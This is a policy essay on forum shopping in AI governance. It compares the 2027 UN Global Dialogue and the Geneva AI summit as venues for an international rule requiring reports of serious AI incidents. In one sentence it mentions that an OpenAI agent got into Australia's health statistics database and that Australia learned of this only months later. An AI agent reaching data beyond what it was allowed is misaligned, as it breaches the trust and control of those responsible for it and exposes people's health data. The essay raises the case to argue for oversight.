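Forum shopping means taking an issue to the body most likely to give a government the answer it wants. Intellectual property is a well-known case. In the 1980s the United States and Europe were dissatisfied with the UN agency responsible for it, where developing countries were in the majority, so they moved the subject into trade negotiations. There they could offer access to their markets in return for stricter rules, which they got in a 1994 treaty. Developing countries later took their objections to the World Health Organization and UN human rights bodies. The legal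 scholar Laurence Helfer called this "regime shifting" in 2004.

Governments could choose among several AI forums in the summer of 2026. In late June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, and three weeks later China and its partners signed the WAICO agreement. The UN's Global Dialogue met between the two signings and adopted no text. The United States and China each got a text that suited them, though nobody has shown that either meant to undermine the UN meeting.

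Countries compare the benefits on offer as well as the rules. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, want reassurance that they will keep their access to advanced American models. China offers to help other countries build AI domestically. A government that needs either may accept the rules that come with it.

Moving a good proposal to another forum can also save it. In 1996 Canada took the campaign against landmines out of consensus-based UN disarmament talks, and governments signed a treaty banning the weapons 14 months later. Rival forums do harm when they write incompatible rules, or when governments use one meeting as an excuse to do nothing at another.

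### One rule, two meetings

Reporting serious AI incidents is a good test of how the two kinds of meeting could work together, because Bengio, Guterres and OpenAI have all asked for it. A rule could require a company to tell its government within three days of discovering that its AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The government would then have to warn any other country affected. Under such a rule, Australia might not have had to wait months to learn that an OpenAI agent had got into its health statistics database.

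Some places already have part of this rule. California gives large developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027. According to Tanner and colleagues, the two states have worked together on defining the term because reports based on different definitions are hard to compare.

The Global Dialogue and the AI summit will meet seven weeks apart in 2027, and each could settle different parts of an international rule:

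| Part of the rule | Global Dialogue, New York, 3–4 May | AI summit, Geneva, 21–22 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a serious incident | Governments could endorse a common definition, though not for military AI | Participants could use the UN's definition or write their own |
| Who must report | Governments could call for reporting rules in every country, but could not bind companies | Companies could promise to report, each in its own name |
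| How quickly | Governments could agree on prompt reporting, but probably not on a number of days | Signatories could accept three days and a starting date |
| Who receives the reports | Governments could recommend a UN body, but could not create one | Each signatory government could name a contact, but the series has no permanent office to collect reports |
| Penalty for hiding an incident | None | Bad publicity, unless a national law adds a fine |

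Most of the bargaining for New York will have to happen before May, when the co-chairs consult governments on the common understandings. The Scientific Panel could help by comparing existing definitions in one of its short briefs, though it could not recommend a definition. The topics announced so far for these briefs are the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work. If the United States or another government blocked the wording, the co-chairs could still record in their summary how many countries supported it.

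Holding the UN meeting first reverses the order of the nuclear handover, which could be an advantage. If governments agreed on a definition in New York, countries with no role in the summit's negotiations would already have approved it. The Geneva signatories could then add a deadline and promises from companies without appearing to dictate to everyone else.

If the New York meeting failed, willing governments and companies could sign a joint pledge in Geneva, like the "gift baskets" at the Nuclear Security Summits. The United States and China could make it more useful by opening their narrow deal on AI incidents to other countries. Switzerland could keep a public register that lists each promise, who is responsible for it, and its deadline, as participants in the May workshop suggested.

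The rule would still need an institution to run it. Nuclear officials could use a database that the IAEA already had, but no AI body has both the membership and the job of running such a rule. The OECD has a system for classifying incidents, but China is not a member. The network of AI institutes includes neither China nor India. Almost every country belongs to the ITU, but it has given company executives a majority on its AI commission. Its AI for Good summit is due to run alongside the Geneva meeting, according to an event listing on the Social Science Research Council's MediaWell site. Governments could choose one of these bodies or create a new one when they review the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Otherwise, each government that received a report would have to work out which other countries to warn.
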